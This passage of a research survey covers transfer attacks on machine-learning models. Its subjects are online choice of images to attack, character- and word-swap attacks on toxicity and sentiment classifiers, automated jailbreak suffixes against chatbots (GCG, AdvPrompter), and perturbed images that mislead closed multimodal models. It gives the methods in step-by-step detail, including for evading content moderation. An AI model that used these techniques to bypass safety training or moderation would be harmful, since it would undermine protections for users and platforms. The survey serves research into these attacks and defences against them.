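| CIFAR-10, PGD | 70.4% | 76.6% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 66.3% | 80.4% | 84.9% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 72.5% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

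**Good selection more than made up for a weak attack.** On CIFAR-10, PGD beat FGSM by 11 points when the attacker chose images at random, but FGSM beat PGD by six when the attacker used VIRTUAL+. On ImageNet, FGSM led by 16 points with VIRTUAL+. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD examples with a high loss on the surrogate still failed on the victim. PGD can raise the surrogate's loss on almost any image, so a high loss is a weaker sign that the attack will transfer than it is with FGSM, whose single step produces a high loss mainly on images that are easy to attack.

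The MNIST results for PGD are inconsistent. If two thirds of randomly chosen digits fool the victim, the 100 digits with the highest loss on the victim should nearly all fool it, but only 49.8% did. The two baselines were probably averaged over different pairs of models. The random baseline also varied by ±20 points for PGD and ±31 for FGSM, so the gains over random choice on MNIST are uncertain.

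A less noisy test on MNIST used surrogates and victims of the same design, and the random baseline varied by less than one percentage point. With k = 100, VIRTUAL+ raised FGSM's success rate from 72.3% to 98.6% and PGD's from 90.2% to 97.6%.

The gains were largest against **robust victims**. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, again with k = 100, FGSM succeeded on 32.6% of randomly chosen images and 96.5% of those chosen by VIRTUAL+, compared with 86.3% against ordinary classifiers. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that fewer attacks succeed on robust models, but the losses of successful attacks are more clearly separated from those of failed ones.

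A simpler reason may be that the success rate seems to include images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models of that period typically misclassified more than a tenth of unaltered images, or over 1,000 of the 10,000 in the test set. An attacker could use all its attempts on such images, and high loss on a surrogate may be a good way to find them.

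Successful attacks on the robust MNIST classifier were so rare that selection could not find many. With k = 1,000, choosing digits by the victim's loss found about 189 that fooled the classifier, compared with 127 for VIRTUAL+ and 21 for random choice.

**The comparison with SINGLE-REF at k = 1,000 is unfair.** On CIFAR-10, with FGSM against ordinary victims, VIRTUAL+ scored 85.2% and SINGLE-REF scored 66.0%. Albers and Ladewig had published no settings for k above 100, so Mladenovic and colleagues searched for their own and set the threshold at the 40th highest value among the first 13% of the stream. In a stream of 10,000 images, only about 270 later images would exceed that threshold. SINGLE-REF always submits k attacks, so it must have picked the other 730 images in some other way, perhaps by taking the last ones in the stream.

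The results against the robust CIFAR-10 classifier fit this explanation. If the 270 images all succeeded and the other 730 did no better than random choice, the success rate would be about 51%, close to the measured 48.6%. Using roughly the 150th highest value as the threshold would have let through about 1,000 images.

### Streams that are not shuffled

The guarantees and the experiments depend on random order, but sensor data rarely arrives that way. Consecutive camera frames look alike, so images that are easy to attack tend to arrive one after another. If the ten values from the earlier example arrived in rising order, VIRTUAL+ would observe 1 to 4 and then attack 5 and 6, missing the four highest. In falling order, no value after the first phase would exceed those on the list, so VIRTUAL+ would attack nothing unless forced to use its attempts at the end.

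Data collected in advance can replace the assumption of random order. *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* (2019) covers the case where the attacker may choose only one item and an adversary arranges the stream in the worst possible order. The attacker has a sample of h earlier items, and takes the first item that beats both the sample and everything in the stream so far. For h below n, this has a competitive ratio of

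h / (n + h − 1)

which is the best possible. With 500 earlier items and a stream of 1,000, the ratio is 0.33, only slightly below the 0.368 for random order without a sample. The sample must still resemble the stream, so recordings from a sunny day may be of little use at night.

An attacker with a surrogate often already has such data. It could run its attack on a few thousand similar images beforehand, find the loss that only a share k/n of them exceed, and use that as the threshold from the first item on, instead of giving up the first 38% of the stream. The secretary problem assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the values in advance, so VIRTUAL+ is more conservative than many attackers need.

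The attacker also has to know n to decide how long to observe. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that the attacker can choose n by attacking only for a limited period, such as while the car is in a certain place.

The value of attacking one item may also depend on which others are attacked. A car's controller that combines several frames might be unaffected by one altered frame but react to three in a row, so the attacker cannot add up the values of attacking each frame separately. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* studies networks whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, also limited the number of moments attacked, but the attackers needed white-box access and could practise in the agent's environment first.

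Some alterations may also be riskier than others. The attacker then has a limit on total risk instead of a fixed number of attacks. This resembles the knapsack secretary problem, where items have different sizes and the chosen ones must fit a limited capacity. *Knapsack Secretary is not $1/e$-Competitive* (2026) uses SINGLE-REF as part of an algorithm for this problem. As its title indicates, no algorithm for this problem can achieve the $1/e$ guarantee of the original secretary problem.

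## Text: from a distilled attack on a toxicity filter to language models

The attacks described so far altered pixels, sound or sensor data, whose values an attacker can shift by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate symbols, so the smallest possible change replaces a whole character. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) recorded the changes a slow white-box attack made to thousands of toxic comments and trained a network to imitate the attack. They then used the network against Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, without using any of the API's answers to build the attack.

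### Why text is harder

Readers can notice each change to a text, so the attacker can make only a few and has to choose them well. A 100-character comment in a 96-character alphabet allows 9,500 single-character replacements and about 45 million pairs of replacements.

Gradients help to narrow the choice. HotFlip (2018), the white-box attack that Gil and colleagues imitated, represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position in the list identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b at position i turns one entry off and another on, which changes the loss L by roughly

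∂L/∂xᵢᵇ − ∂L/∂xᵢᵃ

One gradient computation gives this estimate for all 9,500 replacements. But the estimate approximates the loss as linear over a whole replacement, and the best single replacement may not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps the K most promising versions of the comment after each replacement and computes new gradients for all of them. It repeats this search from scratch for every comment.

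Because text is made of separate symbols, AdvGAN's method of training a generator on the classifier's gradients also doesn't work here. When a generator picks a character, a slight change in its weights usually leaves the pick the same, so the pick provides no useful gradient. A network can instead learn to imitate recorded edits, which doesn't require a gradient through the pick.

### Learning to imitate the edits

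Gil and colleagues trained their attacker in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate toxicity classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, which Google's parent company Alphabet had labelled and released.
2. Run HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set, until the surrogate gives each a toxicity probability below 0.15.
3. Split each attack into single replacements. Each one yields a training pair, consisting of the comment before the replacement and the position and new character that HotFlip chose.
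4. Train a network on these pairs to predict the position and the character.

During an attack, the network makes the replacement to which it assigns the highest probability, then processes the altered comment to select the next replacement. It therefore needs one pass per replacement, while AdvGAN needs one per image.

The researchers trained three versions of DistFlip, each on the edits from a different search. HotFlip-5 keeps five versions of the comment during its search, and HotFlip-10 keeps ten. HotFlip+ is slower because it checks many replacements on the surrogate instead of relying on the gradient. The table shows what each attack required to change the surrogate's prediction.

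| Attack | Replacements per comment | Time per comment (DistFlip+ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1 |
| DistFlip-10 | 7.5 | 1.48 |
| DistFlip-5 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| HotFlip-1 (no beam) | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip-5 | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip-10 | 4.5 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 108 |
| Random replacements | 56.0 | not reported |

The reported speed-up of 19 to 39 times compares DistFlip+ with HotFlip-5 and HotFlip-10, which need about as many replacements. DistFlip+ takes 12 ms per replacement, or about 60 ms per comment, while HotFlip-5 takes about 1.2 seconds per comment. Imitating the slowest search produced the best network and added time only to the preparation.

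For most comments, though, the beam search was unnecessary. About 15% of the comments mostly repeat profanities and need many replacements. On the other 85%, HotFlip-1 needed 2.24 replacements, only slightly more than the 1.88 of DistFlip+. HotFlip-1 takes about six times as long per replacement, so the network's speed advantage on these comments is closer to sevenfold.

### The Perspective API and the human readers

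Perspective returns a probability that a comment is toxic. Gil and colleagues counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and the rest as uncertain. They altered 136 toxic comments with DistFlip+, stopping when their own surrogate's toxicity probability fell below 0.5, which took five replacements on average. Perspective's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments went from toxic to either uncertain or non-toxic.

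Because the attack made no queries to Perspective, the attacker could not tell when to stop. More replacements would probably have fooled Perspective more often, but with stranger spelling. The surrogate may have had an advantage because its training comments came from the parent company of Perspective's owner and could resemble Perspective's own training data.

Changing the classifier's label means little if people no longer recognise the comment as toxic, so five annotators judged a mixture of toxic, harmless and altered comments. They labelled 89.8% of the original toxic comments and 87.6% of the altered ones as toxic. The altered comments came from DistFlip-5 rather than DistFlip+, which was used on Perspective, but the result probably holds for both because DistFlip-5 usually changes more characters. The annotators judged only toxicity, but they would surely have noticed the misspellings,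 and a spelling corrector placed before the classifier might undo many of them.

### Replacing words

Recent transfer attacks on text classifiers swap whole words for synonyms, which leaves no misspellings to correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use an ensemble of four surrogates. They first draw many random sets of weights for the four models and pick four sets that differ strongly from one another, because the attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the victim. For each set, the attack repeats the following steps ten times:

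1. Estimate each word's importance by deleting it and measuring how far the ensemble's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Replace words with synonyms, starting with the important ones, until the text has changed somewhat more than the budget allows.
3. Restore the original words whose return helps the correct label least, until the text is back within the budget.

Overshooting and then restoring corrects some of the errors in the first step, which arise because deleting a word also changes the meaning of its neighbours. The attack ranks the 40 resulting candidate texts by how well they still fool the ensemble after a few more synonym swaps. This is similar to how MEF looks for broad plateaus with images. The attack then submits the best ten texts to the victim and counts as successful if at least one of them fools it.

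The victim in these tests was BERT, a widely used language model, fine-tuned for each task. The competing query-based attacks could send 100 queries per text.

| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 submissions | Best other transfer attack, 10 submissions | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 70.2% | 38.0% | 63.1% |
| News items (AG) | 58.8% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
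| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 99.1% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

The limit of 100 queries handicaps query-based attacks on long texts. TextFooler, for example, also ranks words by deleting them one at a time, so on a review of more than 100 words it would presumably run out of queries before replacing anything. It succeeded on 47.1% of the short film reviews and 7.1% of the long ones. The comparison with the other transfer attacks is fairer, and SEP-Attack outperforms them by a large margin.

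Most of that lead seems to come from the replace-and-restore search. Success on the news items fell only from 58.8% to 57.3% with ordinary random weights for the surrogates, and to 58.4% without the final ranking.

Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews. Against Google Cloud, SEP-Attack had a success rate of 75.3%, compared with 37.1% for the best query-based attack. Its advantage was small against Alibaba Cloud, at 64.1% compared with 59.8%. Language models used as classifiers were easier to fool on reviews than on news. The success rates on Yelp and AG were 65.0% and 38.7% for Llama 3 8B, and 64.4% and 32.3% for GPT-3.5. Both models are fairly old by 2026.

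These rates count every changed label, including any where a poorly chosen synonym changed the review's meaning. An operator who sees ten versions of one review also has some warning of an attack. SEP-Attack is slow, taking 20.6 seconds on news items and 245 seconds on Yelp reviews, apparently per text.

### One suffix, or a model that writes them

Chatbots write text instead of assigning labels, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. An attack on such a model, often called a jailbreak, succeeds if the model complies with a request it should refuse. Researchers automate these attacks to find weaknesses before others do. Both forms of amortisation used in attacks on image models also appear in these attacks.

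In text, the counterpart of a universal perturbation is a fixed string that the attacker adds to any input. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a string of five tokens (words or pieces of words) lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a string of ten lowered it to 0.4%. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues extended the idea to chatbots. Their method, GCG, uses a model's gradients to search for one suffix that works with any harmful request.

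The counterpart of an attack generator is a language model that writes a new suffix for each request. In *AdvPrompter* (2024), Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained one and described it as amortised optimisation. *AmpleGCG* (2024), by Liao and Sun, is closer to White-to-Black. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a later version, AmpleGCG was trained on requests paired with suffixes that a slower GCG search had found.

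AdvPrompter's training took about 16 hours against models with 7 billion parameters and 20 hours against models with 13 billion, on two A100 graphics processors. The finished model writes a suffix in one to two seconds. A separate search for each request takes more than 20 minutes, so on similar hardware the training would save time overall after roughly 50 to 60 requests. Paulus and colleagues advertise a speed-up of about 800 times over these separate searches. A fixed suffix takes about six hours to find and can then be reused without further computation, so AdvPrompter's longer training is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often.

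It did so only on some models. The table gives success on requests that neither method had seen in training.

| Model attacked | Fixed GCG suffix, one attempt | AdvPrompter, one attempt | Fixed GCG suffix, ten attempts | AdvPrompter, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7% | 33.4% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 29.4% | 19.5% | 81.2% | 67.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
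| Mistral-7B | 46.2% | 54.3% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 58.5% | 78.8% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 96.8% | 80.3% | 100% | 100% |

With one attempt, the fixed suffix did better on three of the six models. AdvPrompter needs a few more seconds to make ten attempts, while ten fixed suffixes require ten searches of several hours each. AdvPrompter's suffixes also read like ordinary language, whereas GCG's are gibberish that a filter for improbable text can easily catch.

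These figures come from a program that looks for phrases typical of refusals, which misses some refusals and wrongly flags some answers as refusals. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, AdvPrompter's success rate with one attempt on Mistral-7B fell from 54.3% to 35.1%, below the fixed suffix's 41.4%. The ranking of the methods therefore changed in this case, although Paulus and colleagues state that it stayed the same.

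AdvPrompter can also supply training data for a defence. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to each refuse 2,000 generated prompts. The attack's success rate with six attempts then fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral-7B, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. After further training against the defended models, AdvPrompter recovered to about a third of its original effectiveness.

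### The dispute over transfer

AdvPrompter needs the attacked model's output probabilities during training, and GCG needs its gradients. An attacker who has neither must rely on attacks transferring from an open model. Zou and colleagues reported "a notable degree of transfer" to black-box models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many readers took this to mean that suffixes work on almost any model.

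Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested adversarial suffixes on 13 open models. They rebuilt three of the ensembles that Zou and colleagues had used as surrogates and used each to make three suffixes. They measured a suffix's effect as the increase in a model's share of harmful answers when the suffix was added. The suffixes worked on some models, such as Guanaco-7B, but on average had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B or Starling-7B-β.

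Those three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Using such models as surrogates didn't help. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even suffixes made directly on the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points. Models trained only to imitate safe answers were much easier to attack, even when they reliably refused ordinary harmful requests.

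The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used more varied requests, a stricter judge of harmful answers, and open models with preference training, which the earlier tests had lacked. They claim that most GCG runs fail to find a good suffix and that a suffix made on one set of surrogates fails on most other models, but not that transferable suffixes cannot exist. The choice of surrogates may also partly explain the success on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on a larger model's responses, and if these came from a relative of GPT-3.5, Vicuna was partly a copy of the victim, like the substitutes of Papernot and colleagues.

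Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what predicts transfer. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 tests per model. Their main measure was the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests.

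The best overall predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the activations away from this direction. On Qwen 2.5 3B, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 10% chance to 70%. On Llama 3.2 1B, it multiplied them by about three. On Vicuna-13B, the request mattered more than the suffix, and requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were the hardest to attack. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

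Most of these results concern transfer between requests on one model, which is easier than transfer to an unseen victim. Ball and colleagues tested one pair of models in both directions. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than the reverse, and the push again predicted success. Suffixes made on Qwen succeeded too rarely on Llama 3.2 to show any pattern. The push is also measured inside the victim, so an attacker without access to its internals can't check it there.

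All four models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and commercial models are harder targets. Lian, Pan and colleagues reported in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (May 2026) that most of the methods they compared scored 0% on GPT-5 and the best scored 18.67%.

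## Altered images against closed multimodal models

Closed models such as GPT-5 also accept images, and altered images transfer to them much better than adversarial text does. But most image attacks only aim to make the model describe a different picture from the one a person sees, rather than comply with a harmful request.

A multimodal model passes each picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers. Another component converts these encodings into a form the language model can process along with the user's text. The encoders in GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, but an attacker can download other encoders to use as surrogates. The usual choice is CLIP, which is trained to give a picture and its caption similar encodings.

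The attacker takes a source picture x, such as a street, and a target picture xₜ, such as a dog on a beach. It then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

cos( f(x + δ), f(xₜ) ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the surrogate encoder. A person still sees the street. If the closed model's encoder responds as the surrogate does, the model describes a dog on a beach.

This method needs no labels, so an attacker can use it against a multimodal model, which can answer with any sentence. Any picture can serve as the target because every picture has an encoding.

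### Why local crops help

AttackVLM, an early attack of this kind, compared whole pictures and succeeded on at most 2% of them against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, obtained far better results by comparing parts of pictures. Their attack, M-Attack, repeats four operations 300 times:

1. Cut a random rectangle covering at least half of the altered picture, and enlarge it to full size.
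2. Do the same with the target picture.
3. Encode both crops with three CLIP encoders and average the three cosine similarities.
4. Move each pixel value in the crop by 1/255 in the direction that raises the average, within a total budget of 16/255.

An attack that compares whole pictures can reach a high similarity with a thin, even pattern that affects only the surrogates. Li and colleagues found that this approach gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the victims. When the attack compares crops instead, each large part of the picture has to resemble the target, at many positions and scales. Most crops include the centre, so the changes build up there and begin to show details of the target.

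Cropping the source was essential, but cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the source also worked fairly well, while changing its colours did not. Crops that were too small reduced success. When they covered only 10% to 40% of the picture, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5.

The best surrogate depended on the victim. Removing the largest CLIP encoder cut success on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 39%, and removing the one that divides images into the largest patches cut success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. An attacker who never queries the victim can't tell which encoder matters most, and so has to use several.

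In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also warn against fitting the surrogate too closely. They study attacks that alter a picture and its caption together, usually in three stages. They removed the last stage, which optimises the text a second time, and improved word selection in the other two. On one set of captioned photographs, transfer between open models rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, and the attack took about 36% as long.

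Random crops also have a drawback. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack's gradients point in nearly unrelated directions from one step to the next, even when the crops overlap heavily. CLIP's vision transformers divide the image into patches on a fixed grid, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch and therefore the gradient.

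Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops before each step. If single-crop gradients have variance σ² and their random parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ρσ² · (K − 1)/K

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 19% of its original value. M-Attack-V2 also adds momentum, uses a different set of surrogates, and replaces heavy cropping of the target with a few similar pictures as extra targets.

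### A generator that accepts any target

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained an attack generator for the same task. It receives the target's CLIP encoding and outputs a perturbation. During training, the program adds this perturbation to an unrelated picture, encodes the result, and compares it with the target. For a batch of n targets, the loss is

−(1/n) · Σᵢ log[ exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ) ]

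Here zᵢ is the encoding of target i, and z′ⱼ is the encoding of the picture altered for target j. The loss is small when each altered picture resembles its own target more than the other altered pictures do. The temperature τ falls from 1 to 0.07 early in training, which puts more weight on the pictures that are easiest to confuse.

The generator could learn without labels from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures from the web, because the pictures themselves serve as targets. It doesn't take the picture to be perturbed as input, so it produces a universal perturbation for each target.

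After this training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on a smaller dataset with two more surrogate models. The extra surrogates raised the success rate from 17.5% to 44.8% in a test of whether a model accepts the target's description as matching the altered image.

### Cost and success on the same victims

M-Attack computes gradients through three encoders in each of its 300 steps, or 900 times per picture. AnyAttack encodes the target once and runs its generator once. Zhang and colleagues found that AnyAttack took less time and memory to make 1,000 altered pictures than did three attacks that optimise each picture separately.

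Training the generator took a lot of computation, however. It ran for 520,000 steps on three A100 graphics processors, each handling 600 targets per step, for a total of 936 million targets. Each perturbation was added to five different pictures, which made about 4.7 billion altered pictures. M-Attack uses 900 gradient computations per picture, so it could alter about five million pictures with the same number of computations. The true figure is lower, because one of M-Attack's encoders is much larger than the one used to train the generator. Even so, training a generator from scratch makes sense only for an attacker with a very large number of pictures to alter.

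AnyAttack is also much less successful. Li and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 pictures. Each victim described the altered picture and the target, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of pictures that reached each score.

| Minimum score | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | GPT-4o, M-Attack | Gemini 2.0, AnyAttack | Gemini 2.0, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack |
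|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 31.4% | 76.3% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 6.1% | 44.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 5.6% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues' headline success rates of over 90% come from a smaller test with 100 pictures and the lowest threshold, 0.3. M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, a model that reasons before it answers, but only 37% on Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't protect a model because it happens in text, after the encoder has misread the picture.

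Zhang and colleagues had measured AnyAttack's success differently, by showing the victim an altered picture with the target's description and asking whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. They counted either of the first two answers as a success. AnyAttack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. AttackVLM scored at most 2% in the same test, so the victims rarely rated an unrelated description as relevant.

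M-Attack's success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255, its success rate was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. With 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

### Closed models in late 2026

The broadest recent test comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. It differs from M-Attack in three main ways:

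- Besides the encoding of the whole picture, it matches encodings of patches. It groups the patches of each picture into ten clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest overall matching. Clusters without a good counterpart have less influence.
- At each step it averages gradients over five copies of the picture, with brightness multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 and each colour channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.
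- It gives more weight to surrogates on which the similarity is rising fastest.

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures for each victim, with a budget of 16/255, and required a similarity score of at least 0.5. In August 2026 they tested the last five models in the table, comparing their attack with only the two strongest competing attacks. One of these, MPCAttack, combines features from several kinds of encoder.

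| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 21.9% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.4% | 31.2% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 30.9% | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 42.5% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | 53.5% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
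| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the first six models and 66.7% on the last five. The last five are the better test of a zero-query attack, because Jia and colleagues chose several settings, such as the number of clusters, by looking at results on the first six. IAU-FOA still beat MPCAttack by an average of 21.5 points on the last five, so the tuning probably accounts for little of its lead.

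Part of the lead comes from extra computation. Jia and colleagues gave most of the competing attacks the same surrogates and the same 300 steps, but IAU-FOA evaluates five copies of the picture at each step. With five surrogates, it needs 7,500 gradient computations per picture, compared with 1,500 for M-Attack. In a smaller test on the first six models, IAU-FOA scored 85.5% with its brightness and colour changes and 67.5% without them. Admix, an older method that also uses five copies but mixes in other pictures, reached 81.8%, so other kinds of variation can provide most of the gain.

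The 100 pairs in that smaller test seem to have been easier than average, since M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on them than on all 1,000.

**Newer models are not consistently harder to fool.** At a minimum score of 0.5, M-Attack succeeded on 61.4% of pictures against GPT-4o but only 28.5% against GPT-5.5, even though the later test used more surrogates. Its success against Claude rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 to 53.5% on Opus 4.8. Of the three model families tested, Claude was the hardest for M-Attack to fool in 2025 and GPT the easiest, but by 2026 GPT was the hardest and Claude the easiest. The reason is unknown because the companies don't disclose their encoders. Success could rise or fall depending on how closely a new encoder happens to resemble the public ones.

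Zhao and colleagues report a similar gap between the families on newer models. M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

**Querying the victim added little in one comparison.** In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of the source picture and ask a multimodal model about each version. The answers show which regions most affect the model's description, and the attack concentrates its changes there. The best result on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 93% when the attacker queries an open model and 97% when the attacker queries the victim, which requires queries for every picture during the attack.

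**Simple filters weaken the attack but don't stop it.** In the test with 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success only from 85.5% to 80.3%. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%, close to the 58.7% achieved with DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations. The attack was not adapted to these filters, so an attacker who expected them would probably do better.

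### Who decides that the attack worked

Jia and colleagues asked each victim to describe the altered image in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o scored the similarity between that answer and the same victim's description of the target image. Its instructions were to give 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but describe different things, and 0.5 or above to texts that share a subject, even if details are missing.

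The threshold of 0.3 in the first M-Attack paper therefore counts many loose matches as successes. On GPT-4o, 29% of the M-Attack pictures that passed it scored below 0.5, as did 80% of AnyAttack's. Li and colleagues also listed several keywords for each target by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o look for them in the answers. GPT-4o's descriptions of M-Attack's pictures contained at least one keyword in 82% of cases, at least half in 54%, and all in 13%.

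Even a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the description omits the original picture, because GPT-4o's instructions are to give high scores to texts with extra information, as long as nothing contradicts the other text. A model that mentioned both the street and the dog might count as fooled. The 25-word limit also leaves the victim little room to add that the picture looks distorted.

People might notice the distortion too. For three examples, Jia and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30.9 decibels, or a typical change of about 7 steps out of 255 per value. The same pictures averaged 0.77 on a common index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. IAU-FOA scored better than its competitors on both measures, but a similarity score of 0.77 casts doubt on the claim, often made in this field's papers, that the changes are invisible.

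A wrong description of an altered image can do harm only when someone other than the uploader relies on it. The uploader usually knows what the image shows and could get the same description by uploading the target image. Zhang and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where an attacker could make a harmless landscape register as violent or help harmful material get through. Any harmless description would be enough to hide harmful material, so the success rates for specific targets probably understate the risk. None of these tests attacked a working moderation system, which might combine several models with human review.

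### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

An altered picture could do more direct harm if it worked as a jailbreak. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make such pictures in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), using more than 40 open models. They optimised each picture to work with many harmful requests, first against one model and then against several at once. The pictures reliably jailbroke the models they were made on but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

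The pictures transferred partially only between models that started from the same parameters and differed slightly in their training data, and between earlier and later stages of one model's training. Attacking a larger group of models very similar to the victim also improved transfer, but an outsider has no such group for GPT or Claude.

In 2025, Isha Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offered an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that distinguishes attacks that change a model's input data from attacks that change its internal representations. Suppose model A computes its output as W·h from an internal vector h. Model B applies a rotation Q to h and uses the weights W·Qᵀ. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both equally. But adding a vector d to each model's internal vector changes A's output by W·d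 and B's by W·Qᵀ·d, which can be completely different.

An image jailbreak works much like this second kind of attack, because the language model receives the picture only as internal vectors. Optimising the picture can produce vectors that no ordinary picture would produce and that make one model comply. Another model may represent the same content in different directions, in which case the vectors have no special effect on it.

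M-Attack and its successors make one picture resemble another, such as a picture of a dog, which doesn't require such unusual vectors. Encoders trained on similar pictures tend to represent dogs in similar ways, and the language model then describes the dog as it would in any other picture.

To test their explanation, Gupta and colleagues attacked the internal representations of image classifiers and language models. These attacks succeeded on the attacked model but did not transfer, while input-level attacks on multimodal models did. Attacks on representations transferred between multimodal models only when the models arranged the converted picture vectors in similar ways. An attacker can't check this for a closed model, because the company doesn't reveal those vectors.

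## What the attacks cost and how well they carry over

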